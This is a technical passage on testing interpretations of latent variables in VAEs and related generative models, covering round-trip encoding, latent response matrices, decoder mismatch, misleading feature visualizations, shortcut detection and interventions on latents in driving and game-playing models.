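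Belghazi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Adversarially Learned Inference*, report that a stacked hierarchy can learn progressively more abstract representations. They used a different objective, which sets the generative and encoding networks against a third network trained to tell them apart. Features from their model predicted attributes of celebrity faces better than the best hand-designed features. Zhao and colleagues had expected most of their own conclusions to extend to adversarially trained models, so it is not settled how far those conclusions hold in practice.

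### Why details can crowd out the top level

Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, study the same question using unfamiliar images. They trained a three-level VAE on small pictures of clothing, then tested it on handwritten digits. It needed 0.317 bits per pixel to describe the digits and 0.420 to describe clothing, so it assigned higher probability to the unfamiliar images than to the kind it was trained on. The lowest latents had learned generic features, such as edges, that are useful for both digits and clothing. These features dominate the score because the KL penalty is summed over all the latents, and the bottom levels have the most.

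The researchers then kept only the upper levels inferred from each image and drew the lower ones from the prior. With only the top level kept, digits took 0.881 bits per pixel to encode and clothing 0.579. Reconstructions of digits came to resemble clothing. They built a detector from the difference between the normal score and the score with the lowest level redrawn. The detector ranked a random digit as more foreign than a random piece of clothing 96% of the time, compared with 27% for the ordinary score. They reported results for the cut-off level that worked best on each set of foreign images, so the 96% figure is somewhat favourable, but the improvement is too large for that choice to explain.

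Havtorn and colleagues found that reconstructions of faces lost uncommon details as they redrew more of the lower levels. A man's sunglasses became ordinary glasses and then disappeared, and a long-haired man became a woman. The top latents could still contain information about sunglasses. If they raised the chance of sunglasses from 3% to 30%, seven out of ten pictures would still show none. A row of thirty samples would reveal that difference, but a single reconstruction at each level could not.

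### Newer hierarchies

Later analyses agree that the top latents do not automatically encode information. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this to joint training, in which the lower layers and the decoder can reconstruct the image without the higher latents, leaving them little to learn. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) argues that collapse becomes more likely with every added layer. Many latents may also be unnecessary in models that work well. Hazami, Mama and Thurairatnam (2022) found in *Efficient-VDVAE* that about 3% of the latent dimensions could encode most of the information in an image, with no loss of performance.

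Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026), in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, tested whether upper levels are redundant in VQ-VAEs, autoencoders that replace each latent vector with the nearest entry in a learned list. They compared a two-level model with a single-level one on photographs, giving both the same total capacity and taking steps to keep the list entries in use. The single-level model reconstructed images about as accurately. Making the lower level depend on the upper one also had no measurable effect on accuracy, although earlier work had found that this moves information upward. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show which level holds a feature. Reyhanian and Wiskott did not test generation and say a hierarchy may help there.

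Researchers still build models with learned hierarchies. *Iterative Amortized Hierarchical VAE* (2026) infers the levels one at a time from the top, starting each from the encoder's estimate and then adjusting it in small steps to improve the reconstruction. Other recent systems decide in advance what each level should hold. *Nested Diffusion Models Using Hierarchical Latent Priors* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) takes the contents of each level from an image-recognition network with fixed weights. The top level describes the whole image, and lower levels describe smaller and smaller patches. A separate diffusion model generates each level, given those above, by starting from random noise and gradually removing it.

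Zhang and colleagues print the kind of grid described at the start of this section. Each row keeps the latents down to some level and redraws the rest, and the pictures go from sharing a general subject to differing only in fine details. They also found that when the top level contained too much detail, the image generator nearly copied the original picture each time, so resampling the lower level changed almost nothing, a problem that is easy to see in a grid. They fixed this by adding random noise to the top-level features during training. Before the fix, the top latent would have accounted for close to 100% of the variance in any feature, because it was acting as a compressed copy of the image.

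*Trajectory Forcing* (2026) similarly builds its levels by grouping the features of a pretrained vision network, and each intermediate state can be turned into a picture and edited. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) finds a hierarchy inside an ordinary diffusion model by treating the noisy early stages of generation as abstract concepts and the later, cleaner stages as details. In both cases the researchers choose which level or stage counts as abstract, and they can check that choice by resampling everything after it and looking at the resulting pictures.

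## Testing whether the model recognises its own samples

The steps so far only go from latents to data. To check an interpretation they produce, an investigator can set a latent, decode it, encode the resulting picture, and compare the recovered latent with the original. This needs no labels or real images. It is less obvious what counts as passing, because even perfect recognition doesn't return exactly the original value.

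### What comes back from a perfect encoder

In the two-pixel model used earlier, setting z₁ to 1 and z₂ to 0 produces the picture (1, 0), apart from noise. Encoding that picture returns z₁ ≈ 0.84 and z₂ ≈ 0.08. The estimate of z₁ is 0.16 below the value we set because the prior pulls it towards zero. This is not an error, since recognition is exact in this model.

*The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula for a linear model. The average recovered latent is the original multiplied by the matrix (AᵀA + vI)⁻¹AᵀA, where v is the variance of the pixel noise. With v at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the average recovered values are 0.98 and 0.01.

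Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, prove something similar for VAEs with nonlinear decoders. As the decoder's noise shrinks to zero, the best possible encoder's mean approaches the exact inverse of the decoder, and its standard deviation approaches zero. Their proof assumes an encoder flexible enough to represent any function, and as many latents as pixels, so that the decoder has an inverse. Most VAEs have far fewer latents than pixels. Cemgil's group reach the same conclusion for that case, assuming that the encoder matches the true posterior and that no two latent vectors decode to the same picture.

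When the noise is not small, an investigator can test the returned latents as a group. They draw many latents from the prior, decode each one with its pixel noise, and draw a new latent from the encoder's distribution for each picture. If the encoder matches the true posterior, the returned latents follow the prior again. The pairs of original and returned latents are also symmetric, so changes from a low value to a high one are as common as changes from high to low. In the two-pixel model, the returned z₁ has a variance of exactly 1, of which about 0.71 comes from the original latents and 0.29 from the noise in the pixels and the encoder.

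That noise also makes single trips unreliable. If the investigator samples the picture (1, 0) with its noise, the encoder's estimate of z₁ varies around 0.84 with a standard deviation of about 0.36. Decoding the mean picture or averaging many trips is more reliable.

### What a pass leaves open

The two-pixel model nearly passes the test even though z₁ has a pattern of (1, 0) and a filter of (0.84, −0.76). The round trip multiplies the two, and the filter's large weight on the right pixel contributes nothing because changing z₁ doesn't affect that pixel. Turning the direction of z₂ to (1, −1) flips the sign of that weight, as noted earlier, but the trip still returns 0.84 and 0.08, so two encoders that respond in opposite ways to the right pixel get the same result. A pass shows that the encoder can pick out a latent's contribution from pictures the decoder makes, but not that the latent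 responds only to the feature visible in those pictures.

Real images also contain features that the decoder never produces. Suppose the model has a third pixel, which the decoder always leaves at its average value of 0. The encoder could ignore this pixel or give it a weight of 5 in its estimate of z₁, and decoding latents to mean images and encoding them again would give the same result either way. But on a real image whose third pixel is one unit brighter than average, the two encoders' estimates of z₁ would differ by 5.

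A pass also doesn't show that a latent stands for a single feature. The disc model whose latents u and v each mix size with position does as well on this test as the model that keeps them separate, because its encoder applies the same rotation that its decoder undoes. Setting u to 2 and getting 2 back is therefore no extra evidence that u encodes an object coming closer.

### Why ordinary training leaves gaps

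The examples so far use the best possible encoder. Cemgil and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained VAE does not necessarily encode typical samples from its own decoder consistently. Training runs the encoder only on images in the training set, so the objective doesn't directly constrain the encoder's output for any other picture, including one that the decoder makes after a small change to a latent. Even a VAE that had reached the best possible value of its objective could encode its own samples inconsistently. A VAE has no equivalent of the Helmholtz machine's sleep phase, which trains the recognition weights on pictures the model generates.

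To show the effect, Cemgil and colleagues repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured handwritten digit with an ordinary VAE, and the picture drifted. Drift alone is weak evidence of a bad encoder. In the two-pixel model, ten round trips through mean pictures turn the latents (1, 0) into about (0.26, 0.26), because each trip shrinks z₁ and moves a little of it to z₂. Their more convincing test used a VAE small enough for its encoder and decoder to be tables of probabilities. They plotted how often each original latent led to each returned one. The returned latents were far from matching the originals, and the plot was not symmetric, although exact recognition would have made it so.

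Their remedy, the autoencoding VAE (AVAE), adds a loop to training. The encoder turns a real image into a latent, the decoder turns that latent into a new image, and the encoder then encodes the new image. Extra terms in the objective encourage the second latent to be near the first while keeping some spread. These terms treat the decoder as fixed, so they train only the encoder. A setting called ρ determines how close the two latents should be. With ρ at 0.975, the value used in their main comparison, the second latent should average 0.975 times the first, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

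A variant, AVAE-SS, repairs an already trained VAE by retraining only its encoder, using samples from the decoder and none of the original images.

To test how well the encoders withstood attacks, the researchers trained a linear classifier to read the digit from the latents, then searched for small pixel changes that would make the classifier get it wrong. The table gives the percentage of coloured digits for which the attack failed, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1. The last column is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images inside an image-recognition network. A lower FID is better.

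| Training method | No attack | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.2 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 93.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 12.44 |
| AVAE-SS | 94.1 | 72.8 | 20.8 | 12.44 |
| AVAE | 97.3 | 88.1 | 54.8 | 15.46 |
| Trained on attacks up to 0.2 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 87.3 | 11.72 |

The AVAE never trained on attacks and took 1.5 times as long to train as the ordinary VAE, while the encoder that did train on attacks took four times as long. But the AVAE's pictures were worse and its reconstructions slightly less accurate. The researchers suspect this is because the encoder is so tightly constrained, but they are not sure the trade-off is fundamental.

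The gain on photographs of celebrities depended on the attribute. Under attacks of up to 0.1, a classifier using the AVAE's latents kept 85.2% accuracy for baldness and 68.9% for eyeglasses, but only 3.6% for smiling. Accuracy with an ordinary VAE was around zero.

These accuracies measure consistency only indirectly, since an encoder can give stable outputs under small changes to its input without returning the latent that produced a picture. They suggest that ordinary encoders can give very different latents to nearly identical pictures. A failed round trip on a trained VAE could therefore come from the encoder as well as from the investigator misreading the samples.

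### Changing one latent and reading all of them

A single round trip tests one setting of the latents. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, turned it into a measurement of every latent's effect on every other. They draw a complete set of latents from the prior, decode it and encode the picture. Then they replace latent j with a fresh draw, leave the others as they were, and make the trip again. The entry for latents j and k in their latent response matrix is M_jk, where

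M_jk² = ½ · E[(change in re-encoded latent k when latent j is replaced)²]

The average runs over many draws. The factor of ½ cancels the variance of 2 that the difference between two independent standard normal values has. If the encoder recovers latent j perfectly, the diagonal entry M_jj is 1. If the encoder can't detect any change when latent j is replaced, M_jj is 0, which usually means posterior collapse.

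An off-diagonal entry gives the size of the response in latent k when only latent j changes. Leeb and colleagues point out that a model may spread a periodic quantity, such as an angle, over two latents. Each then responds by a similar amount when the other changes, so the investigator should study them as a pair.

In the two-pixel model, the matrix has the same entries as the round-trip formula.

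| Latent replaced | Response in z₁ | Response in z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| z₂ | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Leeb and colleagues read the matrix as a graph of which latents causally affect which in the learned generative process. The two-pixel example suggests more caution, because a large off-diagonal entry may mean only that the encoder does not fully separate the effects of two latents. In that model, z₁ and z₂ are independent under the prior, and nothing connects them. The 0.08 comes from recognition, because a brighter left pixel is weak evidence for a higher z₂. If the noise variance rises from 0.1 to 1, the diagonal entries fall to 0.4 and 0.6 and the off-diagonal entries rise to 0.2, although each latent changes the mean picture exactly as before.

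Averaging also hides which starting points the encoder can recover a latent from. A latent gets a diagonal entry of 0.5 if the encoder recovers it perfectly from a quarter of starting points and cannot detect it from the rest, or if it comes back at half strength everywhere. The stripe-angle latent described earlier would get an intermediate score because it has no effect when the contrast is zero.

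The matrix needs no labels, so it can't show whether a latent matches a feature that a person would name. To test this, Leeb's group use data with known factors. They collect images that differ in only one factor, such as the floor colour, and take the replacement values from the encodings of those images. If a latent encodes only the object's shape, swapping in values from images that differ only in floor colour should produce no response.

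Repeating this for each factor gives one response per factor and latent. The causal disentanglement score is the sum of each latent's largest response divided by the sum of all the responses, rescaled so that the lowest possible score is 0 and the highest is 1. The disc model with separate latents for size and position scores 1, while the rotated model scores 0 because u and v respond equally to both factors.

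They computed the score for beta-VAEs trained on computer-drawn scenes with known factors and compared it with DCI disentanglement, an older score based on how well each latent predicts each factor.

| β | Causal score, 12 latents | DCI, 12 latents | Causal score, 24 latents | DCI, 24 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
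| 8 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Both scores rank models with the same number of latents in the same order, so the causal score adds little to that ranking. It also doesn't penalise a model for leaving a factor out, so a VAE that encoded only the floor colour, in a single latent, would score 1. A larger β can make latents collapse, so some of the rise down the table could come from models that encode fewer features.

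The method is more useful for single latents. In one model with 24 latents, DCI, which is based on how well latents predict a factor, linked both latent 4 and latent 20 to object size. Replacing latent 20 changed the re-encoded value of latent 4, but replacing latent 4 had no comparable effect on latent 20. When the researchers used replacement values that differed only in object size, latent 20 responded and latent 4 did not. They concluded that latent 4 only correlates with size.

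They explain the link by saying that latent 20 causes latent 4, but this is hard to reconcile with a decoder that takes the two as separate inputs. In a linear model with exact recognition, the response matrix is always symmetric, so a one-way link must come from nonlinearity in the networks or errors in the encoder.

### Regions of latent space that the encoder never uses

Round trips can also reveal settings at which the pictures shouldn't be trusted at all. Training pushes the encoder's output towards the prior, but the match is never perfect. Bhalodia and colleagues use "pocket" for a region that the prior makes likely but the encoder hardly uses, and "leak" for a region that the encoder uses but the prior almost never samples.

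One way to find pockets is to draw latents from the prior, rank them by how densely the encodings of real images cover each one, and inspect those with the least coverage. On a simple set of points forming two crescents, a beta-VAE and two related models had pockets, and latents from those pockets decoded to points away from both crescents. A model with a different penalty had a leak, and it failed to generate one tip of the upper crescent.

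Suppose a latent in a model of faces encodes whether someone wears glasses. The encodings of real faces cluster around −0.95 and 0.95, each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.3. Overall, the encodings have a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1, like the prior. Yet 27% of the prior's samples fall between −0.35 and 0.35, compared with 2% of the encodings. A traversal through that gap might show glasses fading in, with a half-transparent pair at zero. Someone could conclude that the latent encodes how heavy the frames are, although the encoder gives almost no real faces a value near zero. Many researchers also hold the other latents at zero while they traverse one, so every picture in a row can be generated with a latent they aren't studying set to a value that is rare for real faces.

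A combination of latents can be unusual even when each value is common. For example, if two latents place a colour's hue on a circle, varying one while holding the other at zero moves along a diameter, and only its two endpoints correspond to colours in the data. Leeb and colleagues trained a VAE with two latents on points from the two intertwined strands of a double helix. When they moved in a straight line between two encoded points, the output jumped between strands twice. This didn't happen on a path that stayed close to the encodings. In a model of coloured scenes, the image decoded from the midpoint of a straight path had blurry, unrealistic shadows.

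They treat a large gap between a latent and its re-encoded value as a sign of such holes. Given an image of half-transparent glasses, the encoder might well return a value near 0.95 or −0.95. But a gap can also appear when the decoder draws a sensible image. VAE training teaches the decoder to turn nearby latents into the same image, so a latent of 0.6 may produce a normal face with glasses, which the encoder then maps to 0.95. In Leeb's model of coloured scenes, two latents together encoded the floor colour, and real images clustered at ten points, one for each colour. The decoder also drew clear scenes well outside those clusters.

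An encoder could just as well return 0 for the half-transparent glasses, and the test would then pass on a picture unlike any real face. So an investigator should also encode a few thousand real images, plot their latents singly and in pairs, and mark which pictures in a traversal come from regions where the real images fall.

### When generated latents pass but still differ

Many current image generators combine separately trained networks. An autoencoder learns to compress images into latents and to rebuild the images from them. A generator, usually a diffusion model, then learns to produce new latents, which the autoencoder's decoder turns into pictures. The decoder trains only on latents from real images, so it never encounters generated latents during training.

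Lei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Aligned Decoders for Latent Generative Models*, decoded and re-encoded 10,000 generated latents from one such system and 10,000 encoded ones. This round trip changed the generated latents by 0.016, relative to their size, and the encoded ones by 0.017. Using the size of this change to tell the two groups apart gave an AUC of 0.49. The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random generated latent above a random encoded one, so 0.5 is guessing. A small neural network trained on the latents themselves reached 0.96, and 0.95 when given the latents after the round trip.

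The round trip checks each latent separately, so it can't detect that a generator produces some kinds of latent too often. If half the animals in the training images are dogs but nine in ten generated animals are dogs, every generated dog can still pass. Lei and colleagues call this kind of error a shift in distribution, and detecting it requires comparing the whole collection of samples with real data.

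Fang, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models*, found that the difference between encoded and generated latents grows inside the decoder. A linear method separated the two with an AUC of 0.999 using activity from an early decoder block, and less well using the latents alone. The difference was smaller for larger generators.

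They also found that accurate reconstruction of real images poorly predicts the quality of generated ones. Across 13 autoencoders, the correlation between the two was slightly negative. A better predictor came from partly replacing a real image's latent with noise, letting the generator remove the noise, and decoding the result. When most of the latent was noise, the rank correlation with generation quality was between 0.94 and 0.99. Clean reconstructions alone are therefore little evidence of how the decoder will render latents from a prior or a generator.

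To correct the mismatch, Lei's group retrained only the decoder, for about an hour on one GPU. One part of the objective pushed pictures decoded from generated latents to resemble real photographs in the features of a separate vision network. Another kept the decoder's output on encoded latents close to what it had been. The new decoder kept the content and layout of each picture, but white fur was less overexposed, and black fur and dark suits showed more detail. The average colour saturation fell from 0.375 to 0.324, almost the same as the 0.323 of real photographs. Pictures from generated latents changed about nine times as much as pictures from encoded ones.

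This matters for reading samples because the latents were identical under both decoders. If every sample of a wolf had overexposed fur, someone might attribute the glare to the latent when the decoder was adding it. Redrawing the lower levels many times, as in a grid, wouldn't expose the error, since a deterministic decoder adds the same glare every time. Decoding the same latents with a second decoder would expose it. Here, the content and layout stayed the same under both decoders, so they are safer to attribute to the latent.

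The two groups disagree about the best remedy. Fang's group retrained the decoder on latents of real images that they had partly noised and restored, which lowered the FID from 3.37 to 2.81 for their smallest generator and from 1.73 to 1.50 for their largest. Lei and colleagues reimplemented a method of this kind, but it barely helped on their generator, lowering the FID from 13.32 to 13.10, while their own method reached 12.36. The two groups used different generators and test settings, so these results don't show which approach is better.

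### Images optimised for a unit

Activation maximization is more exposed to these problems than sampling, because it searches for an extreme input and nothing makes that input resemble the data. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested how far researchers can rely on the resulting images, which the paper calls feature visualizations.

They began by building networks that make the method give misleading results. In the image classifier Inception-V1, they chose one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts. They then added a small classifier that distinguishes natural photographs from optimised images, and a new unit that copies the feather unit for photographs and the donut unit for optimised images. The new unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. The small classifier was right 99.49% of the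 time. Optimised images are easy to detect because the search starts from random noise and never passes through anything like a photograph.

They repeated this for every unit in the last layer and could make the visualizations show anything, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Another method needs no detector, because optimised images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. In a different classifier, ResNet-50, the researchers added units that stay inactive for all the training images and turn on only at these extreme activation levels. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the classifier's accuracy didn't change.

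Few networks contain such tricks, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary Inception-V1. They made visualizations for units in its last layer, where each unit stands for one known class, and fed them back into the network. At every layer, they measured how similar the resulting activity was to the activity for natural images of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the value for two natural images of the same class and 0 is the value for natural images of different classes.

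The visualizations scored about 0 in the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a cat visualization and a cat photograph produced activity as different as a pizza photograph and a cat photograph would. The score rose in the last third, but a network can process two inputs differently and still produce similar activity at the end.

Some of this difference is harmless, because a visualization might have unusual colours and textures, which would affect the early layers, and still capture the shape of a cat. The researchers accept this but note that scores are also low in layers thought to respond to parts of objects. The experiment covers one network, one visualization method, and only the units in the last layer.

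Geirhos and colleagues also prove that you can learn almost nothing about the rest of a function from its highest- and lowest-scoring inputs alone. If a unit's response always lies between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 for every input is never wrong by more than 0.5. Without further assumptions, knowing the two extreme inputs can't guarantee a smaller error, even if the function is known to be convex or a neural network. The result is about the worst case, so visualizations could still be informative about typical units. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore a network and form ideas, and using other methods to confirm those ideas.

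The proof doesn't apply to generated samples. Comparing clamped samples with free ones covers every kind of image the model generates, not just the two extremes. However, this comparison describes the true posterior, and the encoder may respond differently.

The layer-by-layer comparison also works for generated samples, and it is stricter than a round trip, which checks only the encoder's final output. To test a latent set at 1, the investigator collects real images that the encoder places between 0.9 and 1.1. At each layer of the encoder, the average similarity among these images sets the top of the scale, and their average similarity to random real images sets the bottom. Suppose that at some layer the matching images have a correlation of 0.6 with one another and 0.2 with random images. If the generated images have a correlation of 0.5 with the matching images, they score (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.6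 − 0.2) = 0.75. Generated samples should usually score higher than optimised images, because training pushes the model's samples to resemble the data. Even when the average is high, a trained classifier may still find differences between generated and real images, as one did for latents in Lei's experiment.

Someone could also rig a model to pass this test. They could replace its decoder with one that draws the Mona Lisa whenever a certain latent is high, and the encoder and everything downstream would work as before. Running the generated pictures back through the encoder would expose the swap if the encoder treated them like any others. But an encoder with a built-in detector for generated pictures could return the expected latent for them and process real images differently. Outsiders who audit a model this way should therefore train their own encoder on the decoder's samples, or at least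 compare the results with real images that they chose themselves.

Real images are not a complete safeguard either. Researchers often describe a unit by the photographs that activate it most, and Geirhos and colleagues had recommended combining these with visualizations. But they also cite 2024 work by Nanfack and colleagues showing that someone with access to the model can manipulate which photographs rank highest.

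## Testing whether the latent does what its samples suggest

The tests so far involve only a model's own decoder and encoder. Most latents also feed another component, such as a classifier, a planner or a steering network. That component may depend on something that barely shows in the decoder's samples, or it may not use a latent at all, as the readout did not use z₁ in the two-pixel example. To find out what a latent does, the investigator has to change it while the whole system runs and measure how the system's behaviour changes.

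### Predicting an effect and measuring it

Suppose a driving system encodes each camera frame into 32 latents, and a steering network turns them into an angle for the wheel. In a traversal, raising one latent moves the left edge of the road towards the middle of the picture. If the steering network also uses this latent as the position of the left edge, raising it should turn the wheel to the right. The investigator writes down the predicted direction before testing it, because almost any change in steering can look reasonable afterwards. Then they encode a few hundred real frames, raise the latent by a fixed amount in each, keep the other 31 fixed, and record how the angle changes.

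The result means little without a control, because a network responds to most disturbances. If the angle is a weighted sum of the latents, moving them a distance d in a random direction typically changes it by

d · |w| / √n

where n is the number of latents and |w| is the length of the vector of weights. With 32 latents and a |w| of 10 degrees per unit, a random change of one unit typically turns the wheel by about 1.8 degrees. If raising the road-edge latent by one unit turns it 6 degrees to the right, the prediction has passed a real test. If it turns the wheel by 1.5 degrees, the network responds no more to that latent than to an arbitrary change.

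To make the control change equal in size to the tested one, the investigator should first divide each latent by the standard deviation of its encoded means, because latents can have very different scales. A latent that changes half the picture might have a large effect for that reason alone, so a second control should change the pixels by the same total amount. A random direction can produce combinations of latents that real images never do, so a safer control takes the difference between the latents of two randomly chosen real frames and rescales it to the same length as the tested change.

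### Latents that predict a label

An investigator with many latents needs a way to choose which to test. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) made this choice while looking for shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the label in a dataset but are irrelevant to the task. A classifier that learns a shortcut does well on that dataset but fails on data where the correlation is absent.

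They trained a beta-VAE on each dataset, encoded every image, and ranked the latents in two ways. One ranking uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, a latent's values for one class would have to move to match its distribution for another. The other uses a linear classifier trained on the latents and adds up the sizes of its weights on each one. A person then looks at traversals of the highest-ranked latents and decides whether each shows a legitimate feature or a shortcut.

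Each ranking has a weakness. The Wasserstein distance depends on a latent's scale. If two classes have means of −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the distance is 2, but a cut-off at zero misclassifies 16% of images. If the means are −0.4 and 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the distance is only 0.8, but the classes hardly overlap. The classifier's weights are filters in Haufe and colleagues' sense, so a latent can get a large weight because it cancels something in another latent. A latent that ranks high on both lists is a better candidate than one that tops only one.

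One of the datasets contains 2,533 photographs labelled as good lemons, bad lemons or empty background. The researchers trained a VAE with 10 latents on it, and latent 2 ranked first by distance and second by weight. Moving it from −3.75 to 3.64 changed how close the lemon appeared to the camera. They also looked at the 27 real photographs with the lowest values of the latent and the 27 with the highest. The bad lemons were mostly close-ups and the good ones mostly distant shots, so the zoom effect reflected a real pattern in the photographs.

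| Dataset | Label | Shortcut seen in the traversal | Rank by distance | Rank by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon Quality | Quality of the lemon | Zoom | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| COVID-19 | COVID-19 on a chest X-ray | Patient's position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Colored MNIST | Group of digits | Colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
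| ASVspoof | Genuine or fake speech | Silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |

Müller and colleagues conclude that a person needs to review only the top three latents. They believe they were the first to find the lemon shortcut.

This evidence about the dataset shows that a classifier could use zoom to tell good lemons from bad, but a classifier trained separately on the photographs might have learned to look for brown patches instead. The researchers trained one and made heatmaps of the image regions that activated it most. The heatmaps highlighted brown patches for bad lemons and mostly the background for good ones. The background result fits a classifier that uses zoom, since distant shots show more background, but it would also fit one that uses the background's colour.

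An investigator could test this by enlarging photographs of good lemons until the fruit fills as much of the frame as it does in the bad ones, then checking whether the classifier changes its answer. Enlarging a photograph also blurs it, so the control would be the same photographs at their original zoom with equal blur. Changing latent 2 and giving the decoded pictures to the classifier is quicker, but a VAE's pictures can differ from photographs in other ways that affect the classifier.

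Testing on real images also helps when a latent mixes two features. In the COVID-19 data, the positive X-rays came from one collection and the negative ones from another. Müller and colleagues note that changing the patient's position in a traversal can also change how the lungs look. If a classifier's diagnosis changed during that traversal, we couldn't tell whether the position or the lungs' appearance had caused it. Shifting real X-rays within the frame would change only the position.

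The method can also miss a shortcut that the VAE doesn't encode. According to Müller and colleagues, earlier researchers found classifiers that told objects apart by the location of a single pixel. Reproducing one pixel barely lowers a VAE's reconstruction loss, so no traversal would reveal this shortcut.

### Changing latents inside a driving model

In *Exploring Latent Pathways*, Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024) changed the latents in a system that steers a car. A VAE encodes each 78 × 200 camera image into 32 latents, and a 19-unit recurrent network turns them into a steering command. The researchers trained both parts together on five hours of recorded driving, with an objective that combined reconstruction, the KL penalty and steering accuracy.

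For each image and each latent, their tool decodes two versions, one with the latent raised by 2σ and one with it lowered by the same amount, where σ is the standard deviation the encoder gives for that image. It subtracts one picture from the other, keeps the 10% of pixels with the largest values in the difference, and uses a separate image-labelling network to identify the kind of object they belong to. Some latents mostly changed road edges, and others mostly changed the outlines of vehicles.

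The tool also passes both versions through the steering network. Each latent's impact score is the average of three numbers: the change in steering when the latent goes up, the change when it goes down, and the difference between the two resulting steering commands. Among the 10% of images where the model steered worst, the scores ranged from 0.1 to 2.5, with latent 2 varying the most. Among the 10% where it steered best, they ranged from 0 to 0.5. The same latents therefore influence steering far more in some scenes than in others, which an average over all scenes would not show.

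However, the score depends on σ, which is smallest for the latents that the encoder infers most precisely. Suppose steering is a weighted sum of two latents. Latent A has a weight of 1 and a σ of 0.1, and its encoded means have a standard deviation of 1 across images. Latent B has a weight of 0.3 and a σ of 0.95, and its means have a standard deviation of 0.3. The impact score for a weighted sum is 8σ/3 times the weight, which gives 0.27 for A and 0.76 for B. Yet the variation in A across images changes the steering with a standard deviation of 1, while the variation in B changes it with a standard deviation of only 0.09. The score therefore measures how much the encoder's uncertainty about a latent affects the steering, and it can rank a nearly collapsed latent above the one that causes most of the variation in steering. Moving each latent by the standard deviation of its encoded means would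 give a fairer ranking, and random changes of the same size would show which scores are unusual.

The tool also labels latents that hardly change the picture, because it always keeps the top 10% of pixels, however small the difference between the two pictures. The score uses absolute values, so it doesn't reflect the direction of the change. A latent that moves the road edge inwards and turns the wheel towards that edge would get the same score as one that moves the edge inwards and turns the wheel away from it.

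Bairouk and colleagues tested the model on recordings, where each step starts again from the real driver's data, so they could measure an intervention's effect only on a single command. In a moving car, a changed command changes the next camera image, so a small steering error might correct itself or grow.

Using a VAE may also have made the steering worse. The model's test error was 4.67, compared with 3.22 when the same kind of steering network was used with an ordinary image network instead. The comparison is noisy because the errors varied by about 4 across the test segments, but the researchers describe the gap as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

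### When the decoder leaves out what matters

A VAE trained only to reconstruct images may never encode the features that a task depends on. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) found an example in *World Models*, where they trained agents to play two video games. In each agent, a VAE compressed each frame into latents, a recurrent network predicted the next latents, and a small controller chose the actions. The VAE for a game based on Doom reproduced "unimportant detailed brick tile patterns on the side walls". A separate VAE, trained on a car racing game, "failed to reproduce task-relevant tiles on the road", which the agent is rewarded for driving over.

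The training objective explains how this can happen. It consisted of the squared difference between each frame and its reconstruction and the KL penalty, with no information about rewards. Suppose a 64 × 64 colour frame has a texture that changes the brightness of 1,500 pixels by 0.1, and road markings that change 20 pixels by the same amount. Each pixel has three colour values, so leaving out the texture adds 1,500 × 3 × 0.01 = 45 to the squared error, while leaving out the markings adds 0.6. As calculated earlier, a fairly precise latent adds about 2.3 to the KL penalty. If one such latent could capture either feature, and the loss adds the two terms, then encoding the texture lowers the loss by about 43, while encoding the markings raises it by about 1.7. Whether the VAE encodes a feature therefore depends on how many pixels it covers and how strongly it changes them.

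Ha and Schmidhuber suggest training the VAE together with a network that predicts rewards, so that the VAE learns to focus on the parts of the image that matter for the task. But it might then need retraining for each new task. The driving model in the last example is trained similarly, since its steering loss also shapes the latents.

Despite the missing tiles, the racing agent scored an average of 906 over 100 tracks, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. The controller probably needed only the general shape of the road, which the VAE did reproduce.

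The pictures also leave out most of the controller's inputs. The decoder uses only the VAE's 32 latents, while the controller also received 256 inputs from the recurrent network's memory. When the researchers removed the memory inputs, the average score fell from 906 to 632, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. Adding a hidden layer to this reduced controller raised the score to 788, so some of the drop came from the controller being too simple to make full use of the latents.

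The controller is linear apart from a final squashing step, so the investigator can read each latent's immediate effect on steering from its weight. But the recurrent network also receives the latents, so changing a latent alters the memory that the controller uses at later steps. To measure the whole effect, the investigator has to let the car keep driving after the change.

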